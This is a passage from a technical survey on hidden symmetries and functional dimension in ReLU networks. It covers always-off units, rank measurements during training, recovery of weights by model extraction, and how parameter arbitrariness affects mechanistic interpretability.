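With widths of 5, about 85% of parameter settings are identifiable for two hidden layers, but only 25% of the networks with three hidden layers reached full dimension. The same defects in the second layer carry over to the deeper network, so at most 85% of those networks can reach full dimension. All-negative units and pairs of all-positive units in the third layer lower that limit to 79%, so something else must account for the rest of the drop to 25%.

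A third hidden layer allows defects that can't occur with two. The first layer's outputs generically fill the non-negative orthant here, but the second layer's outputs usually fill only part of their orthant. As a result, a third-layer unit with mixed signs may never switch between on and off, may never be on at the same time as some second-layer unit, or may be on only where the second layer's outputs lie in a subspace.

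The small biases can't change the true functional dimension. If we multiply every bias and every input by 10, each unit's output is multiplied by 10 and no unit switches on or off. The Jacobian keeps its rank, so the experiment is equivalent to one with biases of standard deviation 1 and inputs of standard deviation 10. Bias scale therefore matters only when inputs are sampled, because it determines how close the bends are to the origin relative to the inputs.

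In the experiment, a typical first-layer hyperplane passed within about 0.07 of the origin, while a typical input in five dimensions was about 2.2 away. Only about one such input in 60,000 falls within 0.2 of the origin, so a sample of 8,000 usually misses any region confined to that ball. The levelling-off at larger samples doesn't rule out such misses, because in five dimensions it takes 100 times as many inputs to sample a ball around the origin whose radius is 2.5 times smaller. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the third layer from the effect of missed regions.

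### A control case with one input

In a network with one input, one hidden layer of n units and an affine output, almost every parameter setting is identifiable, so the true functional dimension is 2n + 1 with probability one. Any lower measured value comes from the choice of inputs, so these networks show how large the sampling effect can be on its own.

*On Functional Dimension of Univariate ReLU Neural Networks* (Liang, 2024) studies ReLU networks with one input. If the weights and biases are independent standard normal variables, each breakpoint −b/w follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a peak at zero and very heavy tails, so many breakpoints cluster near zero while a few lie far out. In simulations with up to about 20,000 hidden units, roughly half of the regions between breakpoints were far smaller than the rest.

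Liang then counted only regions that a random input hits with probability at least ε. In 2,000 random networks with 11 hidden units, tested at 10,000 inputs each, the resulting dimension stayed well below the maximum of 23 for ε = 0.1 and approached 23 only as ε fell towards 10⁻¹³. For wide networks, Liang estimates that about 40% of the regions are large enough to count, but the thesis also uses 40% as the total probability of those regions, which is a different quantity.

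Liang also claims in the thesis that a linear relation between on/off patterns usually lowers the bound from 2n + 1 to 2n. The two-unit example above contradicts this. From left to right, its patterns are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), where 1 means on. The middle pattern is the sum of the other two, and the middle slope is likewise −1 + 2 = 1. Yet the functional dimension is 2n + 1 = 5, because the bound already accounts for this relation. Liang also says later that generic settings reach 2n + 1.

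### Later results on the rank

*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies the rank for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, with the on/off patterns held fixed. In one example, with architecture (3, 4, 3) and two blocks of inputs with different patterns, the dimension is 17 instead of the 18 expected from counting parameters. The rank can therefore be lower than expected when the inputs reach only a few activation regions.

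The 2026 theorem by Grillo and Montúfar establishes the maximum functional dimension over all parameter settings, but not how often random weights reach it. They contrast this with results showing that random networks with enough parameters have, with high probability, a neural tangent kernel of full rank. This kernel is a matrix that describes how a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. For a given set of inputs, it equals the Jacobian times its transpose, so it has the same rank as the Jacobian. Full rank in those results means one dimension for each output at each data point, which requires at least that many parameters. Measuring functional dimension instead requires enough inputs that only the parameters limit the rank.

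## How close trained networks come to the exceptions

Trained weights rarely satisfy an exact equation such as w₁b₂ = w₂b₁, but they can come close. Near an exception, a large change in the weights may barely alter the function, even if the function still determines the weights exactly.

Take two units whose breakpoints are a distance e apart:

f(x) = a₁[x]₊ + a₂[x − e]₊.

Moving outgoing weight d from the second unit to the first changes f by d([x]₊ − [x − e]₊). This difference is zero up to x = 0, rises to d·e at x = e and stays there. If e = 0.001 and d = 1, the move turns [x]₊ + [x − 0.001]₊ into 2[x]₊, which no longer uses the second unit, and changes no output by more than 0.001.

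The functional dimension can't detect this, because a rank counts a direction in full even if it barely affects the outputs. The singular values of the Jacobian measure how strongly each direction affects the outputs. Suppose only a₁ and a₂ can change, and we use 10,000 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The singular values are then about 82 for raising both weights together and 0.035 for moving weight from one unit to the other. Both are nonzero, so the rank is 2.

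### Must similar functions have similar weights?

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, turned the question around and asked whether two networks with similar functions must have similar weights. A function has many settings, so they only require one of them to be close. They call a set of settings inverse stable, with constants s and α, if for every setting Γ in the set and every function g that the set can compute, some setting Φ in the set computes g and satisfies

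‖Φ − Γ‖ ≤ s · ‖g − f_Γ‖^α.

Here f_Γ is the function that Γ computes, and ‖Φ − Γ‖ is the largest change in any single weight.

If ‖g − f_Γ‖ is the largest difference in output, no such bound holds for the two-unit example. The functions [x]₊ + [x − e]₊ and 3[x]₊ − [x − e]₊ differ by at most 2e. But any two-unit network for the second function needs one negative outgoing weight, so some weight must change by more than 1, however small e is.

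The slopes of these two functions differ by 2 between 0 and e, even if that interval is very short. Berner and colleagues therefore measured the distance between functions by the largest difference in slope. They found that stability can still fail for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In each row of this table, the slopes of the two functions differ by at most 1/k, but the weights have to change by at least a fixed amount, however large k is.

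| Weakness of the network | Network | Function with almost the same slopes |
|---|---|---|
| a zero outgoing weight | 0·[x₁]₊ | [x₂]₊/k |
| two units with the same direction | [x₁]₊ + [x₁]₊ | 2[x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊/k |
| opposite pairs that cancel | [x₁]₊ − [−x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊ + [−x₁ − x₂]₊ − [x₁ + x₂]₊ | [x₁ − x₂]₊/k |

In the first two rows, for example, a unit that responds to x₁ has to shift towards responding to x₂. Reversing units whose slopes almost cancel causes a similar failure. In an example with three units and weights of size about k, reversing all three changes the slopes by only 3 but requires some weight to change by at least k.

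Berner and colleagues then excluded these cases. They required each unit's largest incoming and outgoing weights to have equal size, no two units to have the same direction, and two coordinates of every incoming weight vector to be positive, which rules out opposite units. Under these conditions, no weight needs to change by more than four times the square root of the difference in slope. If the slopes differ by 0.0001, some choice of weights produces the second function with every weight within 0.04 of its original value. The bound involves a square root because a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size needs weights of about 0.01 to contribute a slope of 0.0001.

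This guarantee requires the slopes to be close everywhere. A training set doesn't determine the slope on an interval that contains none of its inputs, so two networks that agree on all the data may still have very different weights. Berner and colleagues also left the question open for deeper networks.

Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so a unit that starts balanced stays balanced. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) worked out what happens to unbalanced units in networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. For example, if a unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, with ‖w‖² − a² = −0.25, then a² is always at least 0.25, so a can't reach zero or change sign. If the difference is +0.25 instead, a can reach zero but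 w can't. The starting weights therefore determine which zero-weight exceptions gradient flow can reach.

### The rank during training

No one appears to have surveyed trained networks for hidden symmetries. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) made the closest measurement in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, where they tracked the rank of the Jacobian during training. Their main network had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of width 30 and ten outputs. They trained it for 3,000 epochs on 6,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden units, so the maximum rank of the Jacobian was 25,720 − 90 = 25,630.

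On 20,000 random Gaussian inputs, the rank started at this maximum and ended 861 lower, at 24,769, a drop of 3.4%. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe this run as one of the less common cases. In a separate experiment with widths from 1 to 85, the rank was nearly always at its maximum after 1,000 epochs, so most of those networks had no continuous hidden symmetries near their trained settings.

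The shortfall of 861 is harder to interpret. In the second hidden layer, 14 always-off units would remove 840 dimensions, and 29 always-on units would remove 841, so the total doesn't identify the cause. The sample may also have missed some activation regions. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues bound the probability of this, but with 20,000 inputs the bound is informative only if every activation region has a probability above about 12%. The first layer's 30 hyperplanes alone generically divide a 784-dimensional input space into more than a billion regions.

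Numerical precision also affects the computed rank, because software has to treat singular values below some threshold as zero. NumPy, one of the tools the paper names for computing the rank, sets the default threshold to the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the machine precision. For 20,000 inputs and ten outputs, the threshold is about 2.4% of the largest singular value in single precision and about 4 · 10⁻¹¹ of it in double precision. In single precision, a direction as weak as the 0.035 in the opening example would count as missing. A falling rank may therefore mean that the network is approaching an exception but has not reached it.

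On the training images, the rank fell throughout training. On 20,000 test images it also fell, but more slowly. The images stay the same during training, so the decline must come from changes in the weights. The images do explain part of the gap between the rank and its maximum. For example, a pixel that is black in every image leaves 30 first-layer weights undetermined, however the network is trained. The number of images doesn't explain the gap, since 6,000 images with ten outputs each give 60,000 numbers, more than twice the number of parameters.

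The decline also depends on the task. When Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong noise to the images, the rank on the training images after training came close to the maximum. Giving some of the images random labels also raised the rank in networks of width 50 and 60. They conclude that training favours parameter settings with a low rank on the data. In their networks, the function on all inputs usually determines the weights at least locally, but the weights can still move in many directions without changing the outputs on digit images.

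### Off on the data, or off everywhere

Most measurements of always-off units record which units stay off on a dataset, which doesn't show that they are off on every input. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) contains an extreme case, a network with one hidden layer of 16 units trained to tell fours from sevens on 64 MNIST images. In 7 of the 15 runs that also trained the output layer, all with a step size of at least 0.02, every hidden unit ended up off on every image. The network then gives the same output for all the images, and its hidden units receive no gradient. But each unit with a non-zero incoming weight still turns on somewhere in the input space, and for almost every such network, the function over the whole space determines the weights.

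Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, explains how the position of the data can cause this. He trained agents to play Atari games using a fixed, random image encoder followed by a trainable layer of 64 units. He defines the offset of a layer's inputs as the distance from zero to their centre, divided by their spread. If the offset is large, the inputs form a tight group far from zero, and a unit's randomly placed boundary usually misses the whole group, so the unit is either on for every input or off for every input.

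Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the encoder's outputs had a median offset of 27.5. For comparison, activations of the language model GPT-2 had an offset of 0.9. After training, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the Pong agents were still alive. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 units stayed alive. Counting dead units can miss some exceptions, since a unit that is on for every screen also counts as alive.

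Training can also turn units off. Norton trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features, on GPT-2 activations whose offset he had raised to four and eight times its normal value. At a learning rate of 0.001, most of the dead units died during training, usually within the first 50 steps. He suggests the number of incoming weights is one reason. The Adam optimizer changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, but if a unit has 3,136 incoming weights and all the changes push its input sum the same way, their effects add up. He considers the evidence for this explanation weaker than the evidence for the effect of the offset. His networks were small, and in the game agents, changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs.

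### Units that are off for a whole class

In larger classifiers, a unit may be off for one class of images and on for another. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets, with ten runs per dataset. They counted the units in the last hidden layer that were off for every training image of a given class, then averaged the counts over classes.

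| Dataset | Off for a class at the start | Partway through training | At the end | Off for some classes but not all, at the end | Most that could be off for every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 14% | 26% | 60% | 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 10% | 29% | 79% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 3% | 24% | 51% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 6% | 56% | almost 100% | less than 0.1% |

The last column follows from the paper's counts. On CIFAR-100, an average of 4,095 of the 4,096 units were off for some classes and on for others, so at most one could have been off for every class. In the other networks, each unit that was off for only some classes accounts for at least one of the class counts, which limits how many units could be off for every class. The true number could be zero in all four networks.

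If a unit is off for one class, its parameters have no effect on the outputs for that class, but the outputs for other classes still depend on them. The high figure for CIFAR-100 therefore doesn't mean that half the layer is redundant. The counts show that, late in training, the outputs for each class increasingly determine fewer of these networks' weights.

Some smaller networks have far fewer units that are always off or always on across all inputs. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) tested an attack that reconstructs a network from its predicted labels, using networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers of width 128, they excluded only 2 of the 512 units in layers 2 to 5 as always off or always on. Their networks of width 16 contained some units that were off or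 almost always off, but they found none that was always on.

They also distinguish three reasons why a unit's boundary may fail to reveal one of its incoming weights:

- The earlier unit is on along only a small part of the boundary, so finding the weight takes many queries.
- The earlier unit is off along the whole boundary, but both units are on together somewhere else.
- The two units are never on together.

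Only the last case is a hidden symmetry, the one Grigsby and colleagues described for units that are never coactive. In the other cases the weight affects the function, and Ito and colleagues recovered such weights by searching for better inputs or using boundaries in the next layer. The case that needs many queries is close to an exception in practice, because a random sample of inputs may never reveal the weight.

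### Language models and rare features

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) had earlier found a much higher share of inactive units in OPT, a family of language models from Meta that use ReLU units in their feedforward layers. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the units in some layers stayed off on over 20 million tokens of text. The layers with many such units were all in the first half of the model.

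Voita and colleagues point out that these units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. If tokens were independent, a unit that turns on once in seven million tokens would have about a 6% chance of staying off for 20 million. This explanation is plausible because they found that many other units in the same layers respond to only a few specific tokens.

We could tell from the weights that some units are always off. In most OPT models, a normalization step before each feedforward layer limits the length of the layer's input vector. If this length is at most R, a unit with weights w and bias b is off for every possible text whenever b < −R‖w‖. Such a unit stays off after small changes to the weights, so its outgoing weights can change without affecting the network's output. Failing this test doesn't prove that a unit turns on for some text.

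Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classifies a unit as dead if it stays off for 10,000 training steps (10 to 50 million tokens). According to the paper, checking only a single batch often misclassifies rare features as dead. A standard ReLU autoencoder has one hidden layer, so a dead unit with non-zero incoming weights still turns on for some activation vectors, though perhaps for none that the language model produces.

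A count of rarely active units can overstate how many are always off. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) reports on an unusual classifier with a ReLU on its output layer, in which 33% of the output units never turned on and 53.5% turned on for less than 5% of inputs.

### How small starting weights bring breakpoints together

The opening example assumed that two breakpoints were very close. Training can produce such pairs if the weights start near zero.

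Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer, trained on squared error. Write unit j's incoming weight and bias as a vector vⱼ = (wⱼ, bⱼ), and let aⱼ be its outgoing weight. While the outputs are still close to zero, the errors are almost equal to the targets yᵢ, so gradient flow gives

dvⱼ/dt ≈ aⱼg and daⱼ/dt ≈ g·vⱼ, where g = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ, 1).

The sum runs over the training inputs for which the unit is on. The part of vⱼ that points along g grows exponentially together with aⱼ, while the part at right angles to g stays constant. Units that are on for the same inputs have the same g, so their directions converge as they grow.

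For example, suppose the training inputs are 1 and 2 and the targets are also 1 and 2. For a unit that is on at both inputs, g = 1·(1, 1) + 2·(2, 1) = (5, 3), and a unit with this direction has its breakpoint at −3/5. Suppose two units start with (w, b) = (0.0001, 0) and (0.0001, 0.0001), so their breakpoints are 0 and −1, and each starts with an outgoing weight of 0.0001. When their incoming vectors have grown to length 0.1, the approximation puts their breakpoints at about −0.5993 and −0.6005. These are only 0.0012 apart, so moving outgoing weight between the units hardly changes the function. The network's outputs are still only about 3% of the targets, so the approximation is reasonable.

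The alignment depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. If they were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the same calculation gives breakpoints about 0.12 apart. Standard initializations use even larger weights, so we should expect less alignment in most trained networks.

The 2026 extraction experiments provide indirect evidence that the weight vectors of trained units are somewhat aligned. To determine which side of its boundary a unit is active on, Ito and colleagues first used a test that assumes weight vectors point in random directions. This assumption held for the second layer of an untrained network of width 128, but not for the second layer of the same kind of network trained on MNIST. The test worked much better after they corrected for directions that many units share. The trained directions were therefore uneven, but this result does not establish how many pairs of units almost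 coincide.

### Activations that gather near a few points

The last hidden layer of a classifier can also come close to the exceptions in which activations lie in a subspace. Late in training, the activations for images of the same class often become almost identical, an effect known as neural collapse. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto measured it by the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them. Over training, this ratio fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST, from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100.

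If the collapse were complete for a dataset with ten classes, the layer's 4,096 activations would take only ten different sets of values on the training images. Each output has 4,096 incoming weights and a bias, but at most ten linear combinations of these 4,097 numbers would affect its values on those images. The numbers could therefore change in at least 4,087 independent directions without affecting those values, or 40,870 for all ten outputs. If the collapse is incomplete, moving the weights a distance t in one of these directions changes the output for an image by at most t times the distance between that image's activations and the average for its class.

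This freedom applies only to inputs that resemble the training images. Other inputs can produce activations far from the class averages, so changing the weights can alter the outputs for these inputs without altering those for the training images. This may help explain why Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found nearly full rank on Gaussian inputs but much lower ranks on digits.

Counts of linear regions provide weaker evidence. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* found in 2019 that networks have far fewer activation regions than the theoretical maximum, both before and during training. But having few regions doesn't imply a hidden symmetry, since the boundaries between regions generically stay visible unless an entire layer is off. An entire layer was off on the training images in the 16-unit network above, but this is less likely in a layer with thousands of units.

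Ito and colleagues describe a related practical problem in the deeper layers of their networks, where even random inputs may produce only a few activation patterns. Having so few patterns leaves less evidence about each unit and can make a boundary from a later layer look like one from the layer under study.

### Networks outside the exact theory

The theorems on deep networks apply to fully connected ReLU networks. OPT has ReLU units, but it also has attention, normalization and connections that skip layers, so these theorems don't cover the model as a whole. Each of its feedforward layers is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but normalization restricts the inputs.

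Many current language models use smooth or gated activations instead of ReLU. A smooth unit such as Swish, which computes z/(1 + e^(−z)), outputs exactly zero only at isolated values of z, so it can't be always off as a ReLU unit can, although its output may be too small to matter. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) accordingly tests ReLU units for near-zero output and Swish units for low output relative to the rest of the batch.

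A gated unit multiplies an activation by a second weighted sum of the inputs. We can multiply that second sum by any non-zero number, including a negative one, and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function. The standard symmetries therefore differ from those of a ReLU network, and a count of hidden symmetries would have to exclude a different set.

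Measuring the distance to the nearest exception can be hard even for simple networks. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) proves that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether a setting is close to one that a network with fewer units could replace exactly. The paper leaves detecting such closeness in trained networks to future work. Some cases are much easier to check. In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, for example, sorting the breakpoints is enough to find every pair that almost coincides.

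## What the exceptions mean for recovering mechanisms from weights

If a network has hidden symmetries, someone who can only query it cannot fully recover its weights, because several settings of the weights fit every possible query. Researchers who already have the weights and want to explain how the network computes its output are not missing any information, but some of the values they are studying are arbitrary, since the network would compute the same function with others in their place.

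### Inferring weights from queries

*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that copy a network's function from attacks that recover its parameters. Hidden symmetries don't prevent copying, because all parameters in the fiber give the same function. For example, an attacker copying [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ can put the hidden line at x₁ = 0 or at x₁ = −3. Only an attacker who wants the original weights needs to know which position is correct, and no query can reveal it.

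Abad and colleagues recover weights from the gradient jumps at visible boundaries. Where a first-layer unit switches on or off, the gradient of every output jumps by a multiple of the unit's incoming weight vector, which gives these weights up to scale and sign. A separate test is needed to find the side of the boundary on which the unit is active.

To recover later layers, the method uses the layers it has already recovered, and two things can go wrong. First, where an earlier unit is off, the jump doesn't depend on the weight from that unit. Abad and colleagues fill such gaps by combining several pieces of the same boundary, but this can't work if the earlier unit and the unit being recovered are never on together. Second, the earlier layers' activations may vary in too few dimensions near the boundary, so each piece leaves a set of candidate weight vectors. The method looks for a vector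 that all the sets share, but they may share infinitely many if the unit is on only where the activations lie in a subspace. With y₁ = [x]₊ and y₂ = [x − 1]₊, for example, the unit [y₁ + y₂ − 3]₊ switches only at x = 2, and the jump there depends only on the sum of its two weights.

The method never detects units that are always off or always on, because they have no boundary. It also misses any unit whose boundary a later layer hides.

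### What can't be read literally

Someone who has the weights can see all these units but may infer too much from them. This table lists what each exception makes arbitrary and what it leaves unchanged.

| Exception | Arbitrary | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always-off unit | nearly everything about it | its output of zero |
| Several always-on units | the weights of each unit | the affine map they supply together |
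| Boundary that a later layer hides | the unit's threshold | the next layer's outputs |
| Two units that are never on together | the size of the weight between them | the outputs of both units |
| Activations confined to a subspace | weight components outside the subspace | the unit's output |
| Units on the same side of one hyperplane | how they share the outgoing weight | their total kink |
| Units whose slopes cancel | the side on which each is active | each unit's hyperplane and kink |

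The function computed by the network [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ does not determine what the first unit detects. That unit is active when x₁ is positive, but replacing it with [x₁ + 3]₊, which is active when x₁ exceeds −3, and changing the output bias from −1 to −4 gives the same function. The function does determine that the output becomes positive when x₁ exceeds 1 + [x₂]₊.

All parameter settings in a fiber compute the same function, so they share its visible breakpoints and the gradient jumps across them. Assigning these breakpoints to units is harder. In generic networks, how boundaries bend where they cross shows which layer a breakpoint comes from, but non-generic settings can produce the same breakpoint in a different layer. The affine map of the always-on units stays the same between settings only if no switching unit reverses.

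### Weights that the training data leave free

In practice, researchers usually study a network on data, where more of its weights are free. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these free parameters obscure the structure that researchers are looking for. They describe three sources of freedom:

- The activations in a layer satisfy a linear equation on all the data. Each such equation frees one direction for every unit in the next layer, or 128 directions if that layer has 128 units.
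- The gradients that reach a layer satisfy a linear equation. This leaves the loss unchanged to second order, though larger changes may still affect it.
- Several units are on for exactly the same data points. We can mix their weights like those of always-on units. A group of ten has 90 free directions besides scaling.

These freedoms may disappear on inputs outside the training data. For example, every member of the earlier family [(1 + s)y₁ + (1 − s)y₂ − 3 − s]₊ gives the same outputs for inputs above 1. If the training data contain only such inputs, s = −4 fits the data but gives a wrong output at x = 0.

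Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, pushes the free components towards zero, so a trained network would not respond to variation absent from its training data. In the example, the smallest weights give the right output on every input, but which weights are smallest depends on whether decay also applies to the bias. If it applies only to the weights, the smallest choice is s = 0, and the unit computes [y₁ + y₂ − 3]₊, which uses both earlier units equally. If it also applies to the bias, the smallest choice is s = −1, and the unit computes [2y₂ − 2]₊, which does not depend on y₁.

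### Removing, merging and projecting

The simplest remedy is to remove parts of the network that have no effect on the function. Deleting a unit that is off on every input doesn't change the function, but deleting one that is off only on the data may change it elsewhere. Merging units that share a hyperplane and an active side also preserves the function exactly. Always-on units can be merged into a single affine map, although the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU layer. Similarly, we can remove a hidden threshold by dropping the unnecessary ReLU, which turns the example into [x₁ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊. This removes the arbitrary line and passes x₁ straight to the second layer.

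Bushnaq and colleagues go further and use the freedom to simplify the connections between layers. Bushnaq and colleagues express one activation in terms of the others when a layer's activations satisfy a linear equation, and then set all of that activation's outgoing weights to zero. For units that are on for the same data, they replace the old variables with mixtures of them. They show that at least one connection disappears for each free direction of these two kinds.

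Neither step always gives a unique or usable result. In the example with y₁ and y₂, we could disconnect either one, which gives [2y₂ − 2]₊ or [2y₁ − 4]₊. The mixtures may also no longer be ReLU units. Take the always-on units

p = h₁ + 2h₂ + 5h₃ and q = 3h₁ + h₂ + h₃.

The recipe replaces them with h₁ − 0.6h₃ and h₂ + 2.8h₃, which removes two connections. But h₁ − 0.6h₃ can be negative, and a ReLU would then set it to zero, so the paper's statement that the change of variables commutes with the ReLU needs a further condition. We can still use the mixtures to describe the layer, but we can't use them as units of an equivalent network.

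For near-exceptions, Bushnaq and colleagues propose an effective parameter count, which leaves out directions in weight space that change the outputs by less than a chosen noise level. They conjecture that a representation free of arbitrary choices would need exactly this many parameters. How to choose the noise level remains open, but they suggest basing it on the question under study, such as how much networks differ between training runs.

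### Choosing the smallest weights

Another remedy is to select one standard member of each fiber. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues studied this for networks with one hidden layer and no output bias in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). Their focus was representational geometry, which they measure with a table of dot products between the hidden layer's outputs on different inputs. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers correlate such tables to judge whether two systems compute in similar ways.

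The function places few limits on this table of dot products. A unit with outgoing weight zero has no effect on the output, but its incoming weights can be so large that it dominates every dot product. For a small logical task, Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute the same function but have almost uncorrelated tables, and others that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. They also proved that in a wide enough ReLU network, the range of possible correlations with a given reference table doesn't depend on the function. With ten test inputs, none of which is an affine combination of the others, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to make the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

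They then select the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. This removes units that have no effect. Each remaining hyperplane then contributes to the table in proportion to its total outgoing weight, adjusted for scale. Under an independence condition on the weights, all settings with the smallest sum give the same table, whatever the width.

We can test what such a form means on the function

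f(x) = [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊ − 2[x − 2]₊,

which we can also write as [−x]₊ + [1 − x]₊ − 2[2 − x]₊ + 3. Without an output bias, the smallest weights for f belong to the version whose units all face right. But if we subtract 3 from every output, the smallest weights belong to the version whose units all face left. The standard form is unique in both cases, yet the direction of every unit depends on a constant added to the output. If the network has an output bias that doesn't count towards the sum, the two versions tie.

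The result also leaves out some functions, such as [x]₊ + y. Representing this function requires a pair of opposite units whose kinks cancel, but the theorem requires the function to bend along every unit's hyperplane. Theiss and colleagues also don't cover symmetries that involve several layers.

### A similarity measure that ignores the weights

In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) tries to avoid relying on arbitrary weights by comparing the inputs that turn units on. He first scales every unit's incoming weights to length 1. He then records which sample inputs turn each unit on, sets aside units that are always off or always on, and keeps one unit from each group with identical records. Two units have distance 0 if they are on for the same inputs and 1 if they are never on together. He matches the units of two layers to minimize the average distance between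 matched units.

Kutomanov tested it on two networks with 32 hidden units, trained to tell whether points in the plane lie inside an ellipse. Both reached about 99% accuracy. He reports an average distance of 0.17, which he interprets as a high degree of similarity, though the 32 distances he lists average 0.18. Individual pairs range from 0.004 to 0.83. He tested only one pair of networks, so there is no unrelated pair to compare the result with.

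The equivalent networks from earlier sections are a stricter test. For inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10 in each coordinate, the distances between their first hidden layers are as follows.

| Networks | Same function? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊ − 2[x − 2]₊ and its reversed version | yes | 0.97 |
| [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ and [[x₁ + 3]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 4]₊ | yes | 0.12 |
| [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊ and [x]₊ − [x − 1]₊ | no | 0 |

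The measure handles permutation and scaling correctly, but not reversals or hidden thresholds. It can therefore place two networks with identical functions much further apart than Kutomanov's two trained networks. The last row gives 0 because the measure ignores outgoing weights. Setting aside always-on units is also a problem, because a layer made up only of such units would have nothing left to compare, even if every output depended on it. The measure compares how layers divide the input space rather than the functions the networks compute.

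### Can equal functions have different mechanisms?

A standard form might fail only because nobody has found the right one. But perhaps two networks with the same function can work differently, and a form that made them identical would hide that difference. The usual argument is that a mechanism also determines what happens when we change part of the network while it runs. For example, we can run the network on one input and replace a unit's output with the value it has on another input. If two networks respond differently to such swaps, they differ in more than notation.

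But a swap can itself depend on arbitrary features of the weights. In the table of equivalent settings, the first row has two always-on units, p = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and q = 3h₁ + h₂ + 2, with z₁ = 2p + q. The second row replaces p with p + q and computes z₁ as 2(p + q) − q, which is still 2p + q. Here is how swaps affect this pair of networks and three others.

| Equivalent networks | Swap | Result in one | Result in the other | Can an input produce the altered state? |
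|---|---|---|---|---|
| two always-on units, before and after mixing | p only, from h = (1, 0) into (0, 0) | z₁ = 6 | z₁ = 12 | no |
| the same | p and q together | z₁ = 9 | z₁ = 9 | yes |
| u and v never on together, weight −1 or −2 from v to [u − wv − 1]₊ | v from x = −2 into x = 3 | 1 | 0 | no |
| hidden line at x₁ = 0 or x₁ = −3 | first unit, between any two inputs | same output | same output | yes |
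| [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ and its flipped version | second unit, from (5, −2) into (5, 2) | 4 | 0 | yes |

Swapping p alone makes the mixed and unmixed networks look different, but only by creating a combination of p and q that no input produces. Swapping both units together removes the difference. The weight between units that are never on together also has an effect only in a state that no input produces. Hidden thresholds don't affect swaps. These differences are good candidates for artefacts of parameterization.

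The flip is harder to dismiss because the swap distinguishes the two networks without creating an impossible state. The flipped network is [[x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊ − 1]₊. After the swap, the original network is in the state that the input (5, −2) produces, and the flipped one is in the state that (1, −2) produces. They differ because the two networks divide the same information differently between their units. Changing the second unit while holding the first fixed preserves x₁ in the original network and x₁ − x₂ in the flipped one.

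Other interventions are less reliable. Adding 2 to the first unit's output at (−2, 0) gives 1 when the hidden line is at x₁ = 0 but 0 when it is at x₁ = −3. But adding a constant isn't a fair test of mechanism, because its effect changes even when we only rescale the unit.

Further training can also make equivalent networks compute different functions. Suppose we train the three-unit function f on a single point, x = −1. All the units that face right are off there, so gradient descent changes only the output bias and moves the whole function up or down. In the reversed version, all the units are on, so their weights change too and the function changes shape. However, rescaling a unit also changes the path gradient descent takes, so if responses to training defined the mechanism, even the standard symmetries would change it.

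A related dispute concerns interventions on trained models. As Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate a "dormant pathway" and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides had different goals. A pathway that responds to interventions is useful for steering a model even if no ordinary input activates it, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the model does on ordinary inputs.

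### Many explanations of one network

Even knowing every weight doesn't guarantee a single explanation of how a network works. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They searched exhaustively for explanations that met common standards in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute.

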